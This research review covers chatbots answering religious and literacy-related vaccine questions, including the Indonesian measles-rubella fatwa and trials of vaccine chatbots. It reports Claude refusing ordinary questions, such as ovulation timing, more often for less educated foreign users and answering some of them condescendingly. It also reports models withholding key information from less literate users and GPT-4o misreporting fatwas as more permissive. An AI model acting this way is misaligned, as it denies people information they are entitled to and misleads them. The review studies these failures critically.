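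Religious questions about vaccines usually involve what the vaccine contains, what the tradition permits and who has the authority to decide. A chatbot can get one of these right and another wrong.

| Concern | Fact | Rule | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig products | Which products the maker of this vaccine uses | Whether need or chemical change makes them acceptable | Islamic scholars and councils, who may disagree |
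| Fetal cell lines | Whether the maker used them for production or only for testing | Whether using the vaccine means sharing in a past abortion | The Vatican for Catholics, and no single body for Protestants |
| The "mark of the beast" | Vaccines contain no tracking chip and leave no identifying mark | What the Book of Revelation means by the mark | Pastors and churches |
| Plots to sterilise believers | No routine vaccine sterilises people | Rarely in dispute | Whoever the community trusts to test the vaccine |

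Sometimes the only question is whether a religious rule forbids vaccination. *Vaccination in Islamic countries* cites a survey in Guinea in which 54% of the public and 20% of religious leaders thought Islam prohibited vaccination during Ramadan. A chatbot could tell people with this concern that several religious authorities say a vaccine does not break the fast. A list of ingredients would not help them.

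### Necessity and transformation

The Quran forbids pork but excuses anyone who is forced to eat it. In *Dire Necessity and Transformation*, Padela, Furber and colleagues (2018) explain how some jurists extend this exception to medicine. Under the principle of necessity (*darura*), a grave threat to life or another core good can override a prohibition. The jurist Yusuf al-Qaradawi set three conditions for using medicines made with pig products: the patient's life must depend on the medicine, a knowledgeable and trustworthy Muslim doctor must recommend it, and there must be no permissible alternative.

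The medieval jurist Ibn Taymiyya rejected the comparison between food and medicine. He argued that pork will certainly keep a starving person alive, but a medicine may fail. The comparison is even weaker for vaccines, because they are given to a healthy child who might never catch the disease.

Transformation (*istihala*) is a separate argument that a forbidden substance can change so much that the prohibition no longer applies, as when wine turns into vinegar. *The muslim patient and medical treatments based on porcine ingredients* describes a 1995 conference in Kuwait that applied this reasoning to gelatin made from the skin, bones and tendons of pigs. Two years later, scholars meeting under the same organisation approved pig enzymes in medicines because of dilution (*istihlak*), where a tiny amount of a forbidden substance disappears into a much larger amount of a permitted one.

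WHO quoted the 1995 ruling in a widely circulated 2001 letter. In *Islamic Verdicts in Health Policy Discourse*, Padela recalls that vaccine companies later sent him copies and suggested that Islamic authorities approved of pig products in vaccines without reservation. But many jurists consider everything that comes from a pig impure. *Animal-derived collagen and Islamic religious prescriptions*, a 2026 review, reports that the dominant view is that the transformation argument fails for collagen, the protein from which gelatin is made, because ordinary processing leaves traces that identify the animal. A minority accepts the argument if the processing breaks the protein down far enough.

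If the principle of transformation applies, the vaccine is halal for everyone, indefinitely. If only the principle of necessity applies, the vaccine is still forbidden, and Muslims may use it only while the need lasts. The academic summary *Religious exception for vaccination or religious excuses for avoiding vaccination* blurs this distinction in one short passage, and a chatbot that retrieved the passage could easily do the same.

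### Indonesia's fatwa on the measles-rubella vaccine

In August 2018, Indonesia began vaccinating children against measles and rubella in the 28 provinces outside Java, using a vaccine from the Serum Institute of India. Parents and clerics soon asked whether the vaccine was halal. The health minister requested a fatwa, or Islamic legal opinion, from the Indonesian Ulama Council, the country's most influential body of Islamic scholars.

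The council, Majelis Ulama Indonesia, published its decision as *Fatwa MUI No. 33 Tahun 2018* on 20 August 2018. Its assessors had found that the manufacturer of the measles-rubella vaccine used gelatin from pig skin and the enzyme trypsin from pig pancreas. Health officials and doctors had told the council that about one in 20 people with measles develops pneumonia and one in 1,000 develops inflammation of the brain. They knew of two other measles-rubella vaccines, but Japan made only enough of its own for domestic use, and WHO had not recommended the Chinese one.

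The council made four rulings:

1. Islam forbids the use of vaccines made with pig products.
2. The Serum Institute's vaccine is therefore forbidden (*haram*).
3. Muslims may use it "at present", because a state of necessity exists, nobody has found a halal alternative, and trusted experts have explained the danger of going without.
4. This permission ends if a halal vaccine becomes available.

The council relied on necessity rather than transformation. To justify treating healthy children, it cited the modern jurist Wahbah al-Zuhaili, who held that a reasonable fear of death is enough to establish necessity, even before a person is dying. It also cited a legal maxim that preventing harm is better than removing it.

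News organisations have often reported only half of this decision. SBS News' *Measles vaccine fatwa in Indonesia causes little worry in Australia* described it as a fatwa "against taking the measles vaccine". A parent who reads that will think the council told families to refuse. AFP made the opposite mistake, reporting that the council declared vaccines permissible "even if they contain porcine gelatine". This omits the finding that the vaccine is forbidden and turns temporary permission for one product into general approval. A parent who relies on this account and later finds the word *haram* in the fatwa may decide that the chatbot or the clinic hid the truth. An Associated Press report on a later outbreak includes the finding that the vaccine is forbidden, the permission to use it and the time limit on that permission.

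Padela describes a case in which the time limit applied. In 2008, the council banned a meningitis vaccine because its maker used pig enzymes. Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to have a meningitis vaccine, so the council then allowed first-time pilgrims to use the banned one out of necessity. In 2010, it certified two other meningitis vaccines as halal, which implicitly ended that permission.

A good answer to "Is the measles vaccine haram?" could be short: "Indonesia's Ulama Council ruled in 2018 that the vaccine from India is haram because pig products are used to make it. But it said Muslims may use it for now, because measles can kill and there was no halal vaccine. You can ask your clinic which vaccine it has and whether there is a halal one now." The answer should name the product because the ruling does not cover every vaccine. In January 2021, for example, the council certified Sinovac's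 COVID-19 vaccine as halal, according to *Sharia (Islamic Law) Perspectives of COVID-19 Vaccines*.

### What happened to vaccination coverage

Coverage in the 2018 campaign fell well short of the previous year's. *Indonesian fatwa causes immunization rates to drop* (Rochmyaningsih, 2018) reported that the 2017 campaign on Java had reached 95% of its target, while the 2018 campaign in the other provinces had reached 68% and was still running. By the end of December, coverage averaged 73% across 395 districts and ranged from 2% to 100%, according to *Factors affecting vaccination demand in Indonesia* (Jusril, Rachmi and colleagues).

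Part of the problem was that some local authorities did not act on the permission. *MUI edict hinders MR immunization drive in Pekanbaru, Riau Islands* (Fadli and Harahap, 2018) reported that a local health agency stopped vaccinating because of the fatwa, although the fatwa allowed the vaccine. The Jakarta Post's *Ending measles rubella by 2020* (2018) reported that some of the council's provincial branches were unwilling to follow the ruling. In Aceh, a conservative province that applies Islamic law, the acting governor ordered a delay, according to Tempo's *Half Hearted Vaccination*. Padela had argued that the council's halal decisions bind Indonesian Muslims because the state gives it that authority, but in practice a parent could hear one answer from the national council and another from the local cleric.

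Jusril and colleagues found that the 62 districts that paused the campaign because of hesitancy averaged 42% coverage, compared with 81% in the others. That gap does not measure the effect of the fatwa, because a district that stops vaccinating will reach fewer children whatever its reason, and doubts about the vaccine had begun before the council ruled. Rumours about side effects were also spreading on social media, and an election was approaching. Some parents may even have had their children vaccinated because the council gave permission. Weak services are unlikely to be the main explanation, because the researchers found that the strength of a district's immunisation programme before the campaign did not significantly predict whether the district fell short.

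Chacko, Kamal and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Toward Measles and Rubella Elimination*, put Indonesia's coverage with the first measles dose at 88% in 2019, within its usual range for the decade. Coverage fell to 72% by 2021, which they attribute to the pandemic. Aceh has fared much worse. *Understanding the influence of religious and safety concerns on childhood measles* reports that only 20.8% of children there were fully immunised in 2023, and that local researchers closely link concerns about the measles vaccine to religion. AFP reported more than 63,000 measles cases and 69 deaths in Indonesia in 2025.

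### Fetal cell lines and religious rumours

The council's assessors also listed human cells among the materials used to make the vaccine, but the council based its ban only on the pig products. Many Christians object to these cells. The rubella virus grows only in living cells, and most manufacturers use cell lines that descend from fetuses aborted in the 1960s. The cells have multiplied in laboratories ever since, so production does not require new abortions.

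A chatbot has to be precise about how each manufacturer used fetal cell lines. Johnson & Johnson grew its COVID-19 vaccine in one, while Pfizer and Moderna used one only in testing. The claim that vaccines contain aborted babies is false, but so is the claim that they have nothing to do with abortion, and a Catholic who knows the history will stop trusting a chatbot that makes the second claim.

In December 2020, the Vatican's doctrinal office ruled that Catholics may accept COVID-19 vaccines that depend on these cells when they cannot get an ethically preferable one. It reasoned that the recipient's connection to the original abortion is remote, and said that accepting the vaccine does not imply approval of abortion. As with the Indonesian fatwa, quoting only the permission would leave out the moral objection and the condition. Protestants have no equivalent central authority, so a chatbot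 should not present the Vatican's position as the position of all Christians.

Some religious objections resemble conspiracy claims. The Book of Revelation describes a mark on the hand or forehead without which nobody can buy or sell. During the pandemic, some Christians feared that COVID-19 vaccines were this mark, especially where people needed proof of vaccination to work or travel. A chatbot can say firmly that the vaccines contain no tracking chip, but that may not address the fear of having to choose between faith and a livelihood. It could add that many pastors reject the comparison because, in Revelation, people who take the mark also worship the beast.

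People who hear rumours that a vaccine causes sterility often struggle to decide whom to believe. In 2003, leaders in Kano, a mostly Muslim state in northern Nigeria, halted polio vaccination over claims that the vaccine would make girls infertile. Reassurance from international agencies did not end the boycott. Kano resumed vaccination in 2004 with vaccine from Indonesia, a mostly Muslim country. A chatbot that cites only WHO or the CDC might also fail to reassure people who distrust those agencies.

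### How accurately chatbots report religious rulings

The most detailed test of chatbots on Islamic rulings is FiqhQA, which Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025), in *Sacred or Synthetic?*, built from a standard encyclopedia of Islamic law. Its 120 questions cover subjects such as prayer, fasting and marriage. Each question has an answer for each of the four main Sunni schools of law, in Arabic and English, making 960 question-and-answer pairs. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Fanar, an Arabic-focused model from Qatar.

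GPT-4o did best in English, but only 46% of its answers were fully correct. Another 38% were partly correct and 17% were completely wrong. Its accuracy also depended on the school of law:

| School of law | GPT-4o answers fully correct in English | In Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Hanafi | 56% | 30% |
| Hanbali | 49% | 28% |
| Shafi'i | 41% | 29% |
| Maliki | 37% | 26% |

GPT-4o was weakest on the Shafi'i school, which most Indonesian Muslims follow, and the Maliki school, which most Muslims in northern Nigeria follow. Atif and colleagues suspect that its training data included more Hanafi material because more is available online. Intisar Rabb's *The Book and AI, Part 2* (2025) similarly attributes AI tools' poor results on Islamic law mainly to a severe shortage of digitised sources.

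The drop in Arabic is less alarming than it first appears because most of the change was from fully to partly correct answers. GPT-4o's fully correct answers fell to 28%, but its completely wrong ones rose only from 17% to 19%. The scoring could mark an answer as only partly correct for including extra information. GPT-4o also drafted the questions and graded the answers, which may have favoured it. People checked the questions and a tenth of the grades, and agreed with one another less often in Arabic than in English.

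Atif and colleagues also told the models to reply "I don't know" if they had the slightest doubt, and warned that a mistake would send them to jail. On a sample of the English questions, GPT-4o never declined and got about 45% wrong. Gemini declined 90% of the Arabic questions and got only about 1% wrong, but a chatbot that declines so often is of little use to a worried parent.

A chatbot built for Islamic questions does not necessarily give better answers. Wahid (2025) asked five such chatbots 80 questions on Islamic law. The chatbots attributed verses and sayings of the Prophet to the wrong sources, oversimplified, and contradicted themselves. None met the study's standard for a trusted educational tool.

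In *Digital Authority and Islamic Legal Reasoning*, Jan (2026) tested whether ChatGPT could report real fatwas. In June 2025, he asked GPT-4o what 14 scholars and institutions had ruled about yoga. He judged six answers right and eight wrong, and every error made the ruling more permissive. In three cases, the model missed a published fatwa and inferred that its author would allow yoga. In another, it linked to a video of a scholar forbidding yoga and reported that he permitted it.

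Jan probably graded ChatGPT too harshly. He marked it wrong for saying that Egypt's fatwa authority allows purely physical yoga, although his own summary of the fatwa says such exercise does not violate Islam. His verdicts on the Malaysian and IslamWeb rulings are also debatable. Counting all three answers as correct would raise the score to nine out of 14, but the remaining errors would still all be permissive. If chatbots showed the same tendency with the measles-rubella fatwa, they would be more likely to report its permission and omit its prohibition.

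These researchers tested chatbots on rulings about worship, family life and yoga, while the main vaccine audits tested medical knowledge, so any conclusion about religious vaccine questions has to combine the two. Together, they suggest that chatbots are more reliable on what a vaccine does than on what a religious authority has ruled about it. The religious tests used models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may do better, particularly if they retrieve the ruling itself, but a search in English may more easily find a news story with half of the Indonesian fatwa than the full text in Indonesian.

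### Answering, declining to rule and referring

The case for chatbots answering religious objections is strongest when the question is factual. Religious scholars need to know what a vaccine contains, how dangerous the disease is and whether an alternative exists before they can decide whether necessity permits its use. If a chatbot refused to discuss pig products because the subject is religious, parents would be left with whatever they find on social media. A chatbot can also report published rulings, as long as it states who made each one, when, and for which product.

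A chatbot issuing its own religious ruling is different from one reporting what scholars have ruled. Ahmad (2026) points out in *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* that Islamic scholars expect disagreement and answer for their rulings before God and the community. A chatbot tends to produce one fluent answer, which can make a disputed position look settled, and nobody clearly takes responsibility if it is wrong. Atif and colleagues quote a jurists' proverb that whoever says "I don't know" has amassed half of knowledge. A chatbot can therefore decline to say what a parent's faith requires while still explaining what scholars have decided and why they differ.

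Referral to a religious leader can provide the authority that a chatbot lacks. In *Religious and community leaders' acceptance of rotavirus vaccine introduction in Yogyakarta, Indonesia*, a religious leader said that people would doubt a vaccine containing pig products unless the scholars endorsed it. Jusril and colleagues found that cooperation between health officials and influential figures, including religious leaders, was among the most effective ways to turn refusal into acceptance. The aid organisation CARE has also worked with religious leaders in Nigeria. Some official services combine automation with referral. Ahmad describes robots at the Grand Mosque in Mecca that answer pilgrims' questions and can connect them to a human scholar by video.

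But a local leader may be wrong about the facts, as a fifth of those surveyed in Guinea were about Ramadan, or may oppose the vaccine, as some clerics in Indonesia did. Only telling a parent to "ask your imam" could replace one rumour with another. A chatbot could instead give the parent a short text or voice message to share with the imam, containing the product's name, the relevant ingredients and the full ruling. If measles is spreading nearby, the chatbot should also say how soon the child needs the vaccine, so the family does not wait weeks for an answer.

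## Whether people with limited literacy get worse answers

People with limited literacy probably get less useful answers from chatbots. Older models made more mistakes with users who seemed poorly educated, while recent ones mainly give such users less complete answers. People with limited literacy can also be at a disadvantage when they word the question, read the reply, and decide whether to believe it and what to do next.

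Little of the evidence comes from people with limited literacy. Some researchers add a description of a poorly educated user to the prompt. Others rewrite a question the way they expect such a person to ask it, or have one AI model play a patient while another explains. These methods can show that a model responds differently to different users, but not how often people end up misinformed. Studies of real people could measure that, but most of their participants read well.

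### Putting the question into words

Suppose a father types "baby hot after injection what do". A good answer depends on the baby's age and temperature, which vaccine the baby had and when. A parent who doesn't know to include these details needs the chatbot to ask for them. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that researchers often advise patients to structure their prompts and follow up with clarifying questions. That advice is hard to follow for people who have never learned to use AI or who have cognitive difficulties.

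People who speak to a chatbot don't have to spell, but speech recognition can garble medical terms before the chatbot receives them. *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (2025) used language models to correct transcripts of medical speech. In one speech recognition system's transcripts, Gemini 1.5 Pro fixed about two-thirds of the errors that were only a few letters off, and the rest would have remained in the question sent to a chatbot.

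### Telling the model about the user

Poole-Dayan and colleagues put a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question. One biography described a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston, and another described an astrophysicist from Mumbai with imperfect English. Two more described people with little schooling: Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, who fixed old cars, and Alexei, from a Russian village, who wrote broken English. The questions came from SciQ, a collection of science exam questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Neither is a test of vaccine knowledge.

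On TruthfulQA, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 all did significantly worse for less educated users and for non-native speakers than with no user biography. On SciQ, Claude did significantly worse for less educated users, but GPT-4's drops were not statistically significant. The largest drops were for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers.

Jimmy and the neuroscientist differ in how they write as well as in how long they studied, so the researchers ran another test with biographies that matched closely except for education and country. The table gives the percentage of SciQ questions each model answered correctly.

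| User described in the prompt | GPT-4 | Claude Opus | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No description | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, highly educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, highly educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

GPT-4's score hardly changed, although it fell two or three points for less educated users in a separate test with other biographies. Claude's score fell four points for the less educated American and 26 for the less educated Iranian. Llama 3 did much worse with any biography, including that of the highly educated American, so its losses are weak evidence of an effect of education. Country alone mattered less. Among highly educated users, it made essentially no difference to GPT-4 or Llama 3, while Claude did worse for Iranians.

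Claude also refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it saw no biography. It did not refuse less educated Americans more often than usual. GPT-4 almost never refused anyone. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's responses to less educated users, and in fewer than 1% of those to highly educated users. In one case, Claude declined to tell a villager when ovulation usually occurs in the menstrual cycle, and suggested talking about fishing or folk music instead. A woman asking whether a vaccine affects fertility might need that kind of information.

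These results are now mainly of historical interest. The team presented the paper at a conference in January 2026, according to MIT News, but the models date from 2023 and 2024.

The closest study to a replication suggests the education gap has narrowed. *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gave models descriptions of users with different reading levels and told the models to answer objectively. On biomedical research questions, Claude 3 Sonnet was right 31% of the time for users with the lowest reading level and 41% for those with the highest. The newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 51% and 52%. However, the sample description of a user with the lowest reading level was of a young student, and a model may treat a child differently from an adult who reads poorly.

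Doubt had a larger effect than reading level. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the biomedical questions fell from 53% when the user was not described to 40% for users described as sceptical and 41% for users described as too quick to believe things. The possible answers were yes, no and maybe, so the model could have lost marks by answering "maybe" more often to sceptical users. That would still be a problem, because a parent who doubts a vaccine needs a clear answer at least as much as anyone else.

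### What recent models leave out

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They wrote 60 low-risk medical questions in many versions, in English and Chinese, without describing the user. Some versions used precise medical terms, and others used the vaguer language they associated with low health literacy. One question was about the age limits for the HPV vaccine and how it protects people. An informed user might ask about "the upper age limit for nine-valent HPV vaccination", while a less informed one might write "that HPV jab, am I too old for it?"

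The models answered every question, and two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in the 230 answers they checked. But when the wording suggested low health literacy, all five models left out more key information, gave fewer concrete next steps and did less to help users judge for themselves. For the HPV question, such an answer might correctly say that the vaccine works best at a young age, but not mention that an adult can still ask for it.

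Another AI model scored the answers for omissions, using a checklist for each question, and matched human reviewers' scores exactly about 82% of the time. The researchers did not count simple wording as a fault. When they told the models to keep the medical content the same for everyone and change only the language, omissions fell for most models, but only by about 8% for Claude and 6% for Qwen, the two that improved most. The researchers collected 300 real health questions from social media, but used them to check how the models ranked against each other, not whether real users with low health literacy got poorer answers.

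*DischargeSim* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested conversations instead of single answers. In it, 18 models explained hospital discharge instructions to patients played by GPT-4o-mini, some with low health literacy and others with high. Most models communicated more clearly and with more empathy when the patient had high health literacy, but the accuracy and completeness of their written summaries hardly changed. Models also communicated better with simulated college graduates than with simulated patients who had not finished high school.

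The scoring considered whether the language suited the patient. A model that gave everyone the same explanation would score lower with a patient who could not follow it, so the gap may reflect a failure to adapt explanations rather than less careful answers. Larger models may not solve this. Among six Qwen models, the larger ones tended to show a wider gap between patients with high and low health literacy, although the trend fell just short of statistical significance.

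### Misspelt and informal questions

Chatbots usually understand misspelt questions. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) attributes this to training text from forums and question-and-answer sites, where people describe symptoms in everyday language. But a model can understand a message and still change its advice because of the way someone wrote it.

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered about 200 patient messages without changing the medical facts and gave them to GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model. Typos made the models change their advice on managing a problem at home about 7 percentage points more often, and dramatic language did so about 13 points more often. Not every change was a mistake, but errors likely to leave the patient with too little care rose by about two points with typos and six with dramatic language. Doctors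 also respond to how patients write, but *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that language style affected models' treatment recommendations more than clinicians'.

Recent evidence on fluency comes from writing tasks, not health questions. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) used an AI model to translate real Chinese requests into English at different levels of fluency, then gave them to 34 models. Less fluent requests got worse responses, although the models did not copy the spelling mistakes. Improving one aspect of fluency by one point on a four-point scale raised the quality of the response by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Using a model ten times larger raised it by about 0.21 points. How clearly the user developed the request mattered more than vocabulary, so a parent with poor English may get a better answer by adding a relevant detail than by searching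 for a better word.

A more realistic method places a real person's earlier chatbot conversation before a standard medical question. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) used this method with conversations from nearly 1,400 people. The researchers measured whether answers were consistent between groups, not whether they were correct, so the results can show unequal treatment but not who received the worse answers.

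### Answers in other languages

*Ensuring Accuracy and Equity in Vaccination Information From ChatGPT and CDC* (Joshi, Ha and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on the CDC's 16 common questions about childhood vaccines, asking each three times in English and three times in Spanish. Two bilingual reviewers found almost no misinformation in the 96 answers. For each of three answers, one reviewer thought some clarifying context was missing. Some of the Spanish read like a word-for-word translation, and some answers left terms such as "herd immunity" in English. A Spanish speaker who doesn't know the English term would miss the point of a sentence that relies on it, even if the sentence is accurate.

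Chen and colleagues also found little difference between answers to matched questions in English, Spanish and Chinese. Few comparable tests of vaccine answers exist for languages with much less text online, such as Hausa, Yoruba or Bengali. Such tests would need to include more than multiple-choice scores. *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual medical evaluation, asks reviewers to flag mistranslated diseases and symptoms, and wording so poor that it hides the medical meaning.

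The most relevant African evaluation tested vaccine answers for Nigeria but did not cover local languages. Most of the team, Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026), work at HelpMum, a Nigerian organisation that runs WhatsApp chatbots on maternal health and vaccines. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a small general-purpose model from Meta, by training it further on specialised examples. Two Nigerian doctors then rated the original and fine-tuned models' answers to 100 vaccine questions, without knowing which model had produced each answer.

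The specialised model did worse than the original on accuracy, safety, clarity, trustworthiness and suitability for African settings. Both models scored lowest on suitability. The doctors flagged 38 serious problems in the specialised model's answers and 13 in the original's. Safety concerns rose from three to 15, and most involved the cold chain, the system that keeps vaccines at a safe temperature until use. Such mistakes are more dangerous when a clinic worker relies on them than when a parent does.

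The training data may explain the decline. GPT-4o wrote about 89% of the vaccine examples from web pages, and clinicians wrote none. HelpMum also fine-tuned a maternal health model on four times as many examples, about a third of them prepared by a clinician. That model improved, and its serious problems fell from 14 to seven. The evaluation is limited because AI models wrote the test questions, no mothers took part and both doctors worked for HelpMum. But doctors employed by HelpMum would be more likely to favour its own model, which makes the poor vaccine result more credible. A purpose-built chatbot is not automatically safer or better suited to local users than a general-purpose one.

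### Reading the answer

The American Medical Association recommends writing patient materials at or below a sixth-grade reading level (age 11 or 12). Chatbots usually write well above that. In *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health*, Jang, Tran and colleagues (2025) measured how several models explained hospital notes. One was a small model they had trained to help patients understand.

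| Text | Average reading grade |
|---|---|
| Recommended maximum for patient materials | 6 |
| GPT-4 on vaccines, in English (Joshi and colleagues) | 12.8 |
| CDC on the same questions, in English (Joshi and colleagues) | 12.1 |
| GPT-4.1 on hospital notes (Jang and colleagues) | 10.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini on hospital notes (Jang and colleagues) | 10.7 |
| Model trained for patients' understanding (Jang and colleagues) | 7.2 |

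The CDC's pages were nearly as difficult to read as GPT-4's answers, so replacing the chatbot with an official leaflet would not necessarily help. GPT-4's Spanish answers averaged a grade 7.9 reading level, but Joshi and colleagues used a different formula for Spanish, so we can't conclude from this that they were easier to read than the English ones.

Length and tone add to the difficulty. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors in India who reviewed chatbot answers about cataract surgery said the answers often read like a textbook and took several paragraphs to explain what could be said in one or two sentences. A phone can help people who cannot read by reading the answer aloud, but they have to remember a long answer and cannot easily go back over it.

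The usual measure for English, the Flesch-Kincaid grade, depends only on the length of sentences and words:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

It does not account for whether the text is true or useful. An example is a typical warning about a live vaccine such as MMR, followed by three possible rewrites.

| Version | Words | Grade | What happens to the advice |
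|---|---|---|---|
| "This vaccine is contraindicated during pregnancy and in severely immunocompromised individuals." | 11 | 22.0 | Correct, but very hard to read |
| "Some people should not get this vaccine. Ask your doctor first." | 11 | 1.6 | Leaves out who should avoid it |
| "Do not get this vaccine if you are ill or pregnant." | 11 | 2.6 | Puts off people with a mild cold, and misses people on cancer drugs who feel well |
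| "Do not get this vaccine if you are pregnant. Do not get it if your body can barely fight germs, for example because of cancer drugs. A mild cold is no reason to wait." | 34 | 3.8 | Keeps the warning and explains it |

The version that scores as easiest on the formula gives the least information. The last version keeps the important details and is still far below the recommended limit, but it is three times as long as the original. A chatbot that tries to be both simple and brief will probably leave something out.

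Efforts to make chatbot answers easier to read have had mixed results. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* describes a test in which GPT-4 simplified answers about kidney donation from nearly a tenth-grade level to about a fourth-grade one. It got 96% of the answers below an eighth-grade level, compared with 59% for the free version of ChatGPT at the time. In *Ability of Large Language Models to Answer Patients’ Questions*, eye specialists rated answers written at a seventh-grade level about as accurate and complete as ordinary ones, but noticed that the simpler answers often left out the need for long-term monitoring. In *RephQA* (2025), models trained to write more readably often became less accurate on public health questions.

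A user also has to know that simpler versions are available. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* suggests using the reading level of the patient's question to guide the level of the answer. People would then not have to ask for plain language. But Xu and colleagues found that models already give less information when a question sounds less informed, so developers would need to adjust the reading level without cutting the content.

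### Judging and acting on the answer

Readers can miss a chatbot's correction. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested this with English, German and Chinese speakers, who rated a statement's accuracy before and after reading a model's response to it. Most types of pushback did not reliably convey that the statement was inaccurate. The types studied included indirect corrections and corrections mixed with agreement. A vaccine chatbot might write, "You're right to think about safety, and all vaccines have side effects. Research has not supported a link with infertility." A hurried reader might remember only "you're right" and "side effects".

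The participants were real people, but they were paid online workers who presumably read fairly well. People who struggle to read may find an indirect correction even harder to notice, though this study cannot show how much harder. Opening with a direct correction, such as "No, this vaccine does not cause infertility," would be safer for everyone.

People can understand an answer and still make a bad decision. Chatbot users in the *Nature Medicine* study that Eickhoff describes had a low success rate, but this is an average for all participants, so it could hide a gap between people with more and less education.

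Jang and colleagues gave participants 15 minutes to learn about a patient's hospital notes by typing to a medical expert, a non-expert or the researchers' chatbot, then tested their understanding. Participants learned more from the chatbot than from the non-experts. The researchers also tested participants' health literacy beforehand, which few studies of chatbots do. But they recruited the learners at a university, so the result may not apply to people who left school early.

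Other studies of plain-language tools have similar limits. Participants in *ReLay* (2026) generally had adequate health literacy, and more than a third used AI every day. In *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (2026), 45 of 49 responses expressed willingness to use a tool that simplifies diabetes information, and its explanations seemed accurate to users. Someone with limited health literacy may find an explanation clear and trustworthy but be unable to tell whether it is right.

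Researchers can reach less educated people by recruiting in person. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) recruited participants this way on a Bangalore campus whose staff include cleaners, drivers and kitchen workers. About half of the participants had no education beyond grade 12. But someone who finished grade 12 may read well, so even this half does not represent people with limited reading skills.

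People may also hide their confusion. *DischargeBench* (2026), another simulation of hospital conversations, describes patients with low health literacy as nodding or agreeing when they have not understood. It also describes them as responding better to pictures and to spoken "teach-back", in which patients explain the advice in their own words, than to written instructions. A vaccine chatbot could use teach-back by asking, "When will you take your baby back for the next dose?" If the parent gives the wrong date, the chatbot can explain again before the family misses the appointment.

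## Whether chatbot conversations change beliefs and vaccination

A parent can understand and believe a chatbot's answer and still not vaccinate their child. A chatbot in China increased vaccinations and bookings without making parents more willing to vaccinate. Chatbots in the United States, Canada and Britain temporarily made parents more willing, but researchers could not detect any rise in vaccination. The best-known trial in which a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories did not measure whether participants later got vaccinated.

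### Vaccinations and bookings in China

Hou and colleagues ran their trial of an HPV vaccine chatbot in early 2024, in ten middle schools in Shanghai, a city in Anhui and two rural Anhui counties. They randomly assigned 90 classes to the chatbot and 90 to the usual local promotion. Assigning whole classes made parents in the comparison group less likely to get the chatbot link from a classmate's family. The analysis covered 2,671 parents whose daughters had neither had the vaccine nor booked it. Coordinators sent the chatbot group a link every four days for two weeks, and parents used the chatbot as much or as little as they liked.

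By the end of the study, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had vaccinated their daughter or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between the groups, parents offered the chatbot were 3.85 times as likely to have done so, with a margin of error from about 2.5 to 6 times.

Most of these parents had only booked:

| Result after two weeks | Offered the chatbot (1,294 parents) | Usual promotion (1,377 parents) | Difference | Parents offered the chatbot per extra case |
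|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | 17 (1.3%) | 1 (0.1%) | 1.2 points | About 80 |
| Booked | 75 (5.8%) | 24 (1.7%) | 4.1 points | About 25 |
| Either | 92 (7.1%) | 25 (1.8%) | 5.3 points | About 19 |

The last column is 1 divided by the difference between the groups. For the combined result, 1 ÷ 0.053 is about 19, so a health service would have to offer the chatbot to about 19 parents to gain one extra vaccination or booking. For vaccinations alone, 1 ÷ 0.0124 is about 80.

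The researchers had good reason to count bookings, because most parents wanted the vaccine that protects against nine types of HPV, and the wait for it was often six months or more, so few could have got it within two weeks. But the evidence for bookings is weaker than the evidence for vaccinations. The researchers checked vaccinations against official records but had to rely on parents' word for bookings because the area had no single appointment system. Some parents who knew the study was promoting the vaccine may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The trial also ended after two weeks, so it cannot show how many of the 75 bookings led to an injection.

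The extra vaccinations also came with much more work for clinics. The share of parents who consulted a health professional about the vaccine was 31.5 percentage points higher in the chatbot group. That is about six extra consultations for each extra vaccination or booking, and about 25 for each extra vaccination received.

### Results by region and education

The chatbot raised vaccination or booking by no more percentage points in the rural counties than in the Anhui city. Its relative effect was largest in the rural counties, where parents offered it were 8.81 times as likely to vaccinate or book, but that figure is very uncertain.

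| Parents | Offered the chatbot | Usual promotion | Difference | Relative likelihood (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | 5.4% | 1.4% | 4 points | 3.84 (1.54–9.58) |
| Urban Anhui | 9.5% | 3.3% | 6 points | 2.80 (1.57–4.98) |
| Rural Anhui | 6.5% | 0.7% | 6 points | 8.81 (2.74–28.35) |
| Junior middle school or less | 6.4% | 1.3% | 5 points | 4.60 (1.95–10.87) |
| Senior high school | 6.6% | 2.7% | 4 points | 2.13 (0.96–4.71) |
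| Higher education | 7.8% | 1.9% | 6 points | 4.39 (2.41–8.01) |

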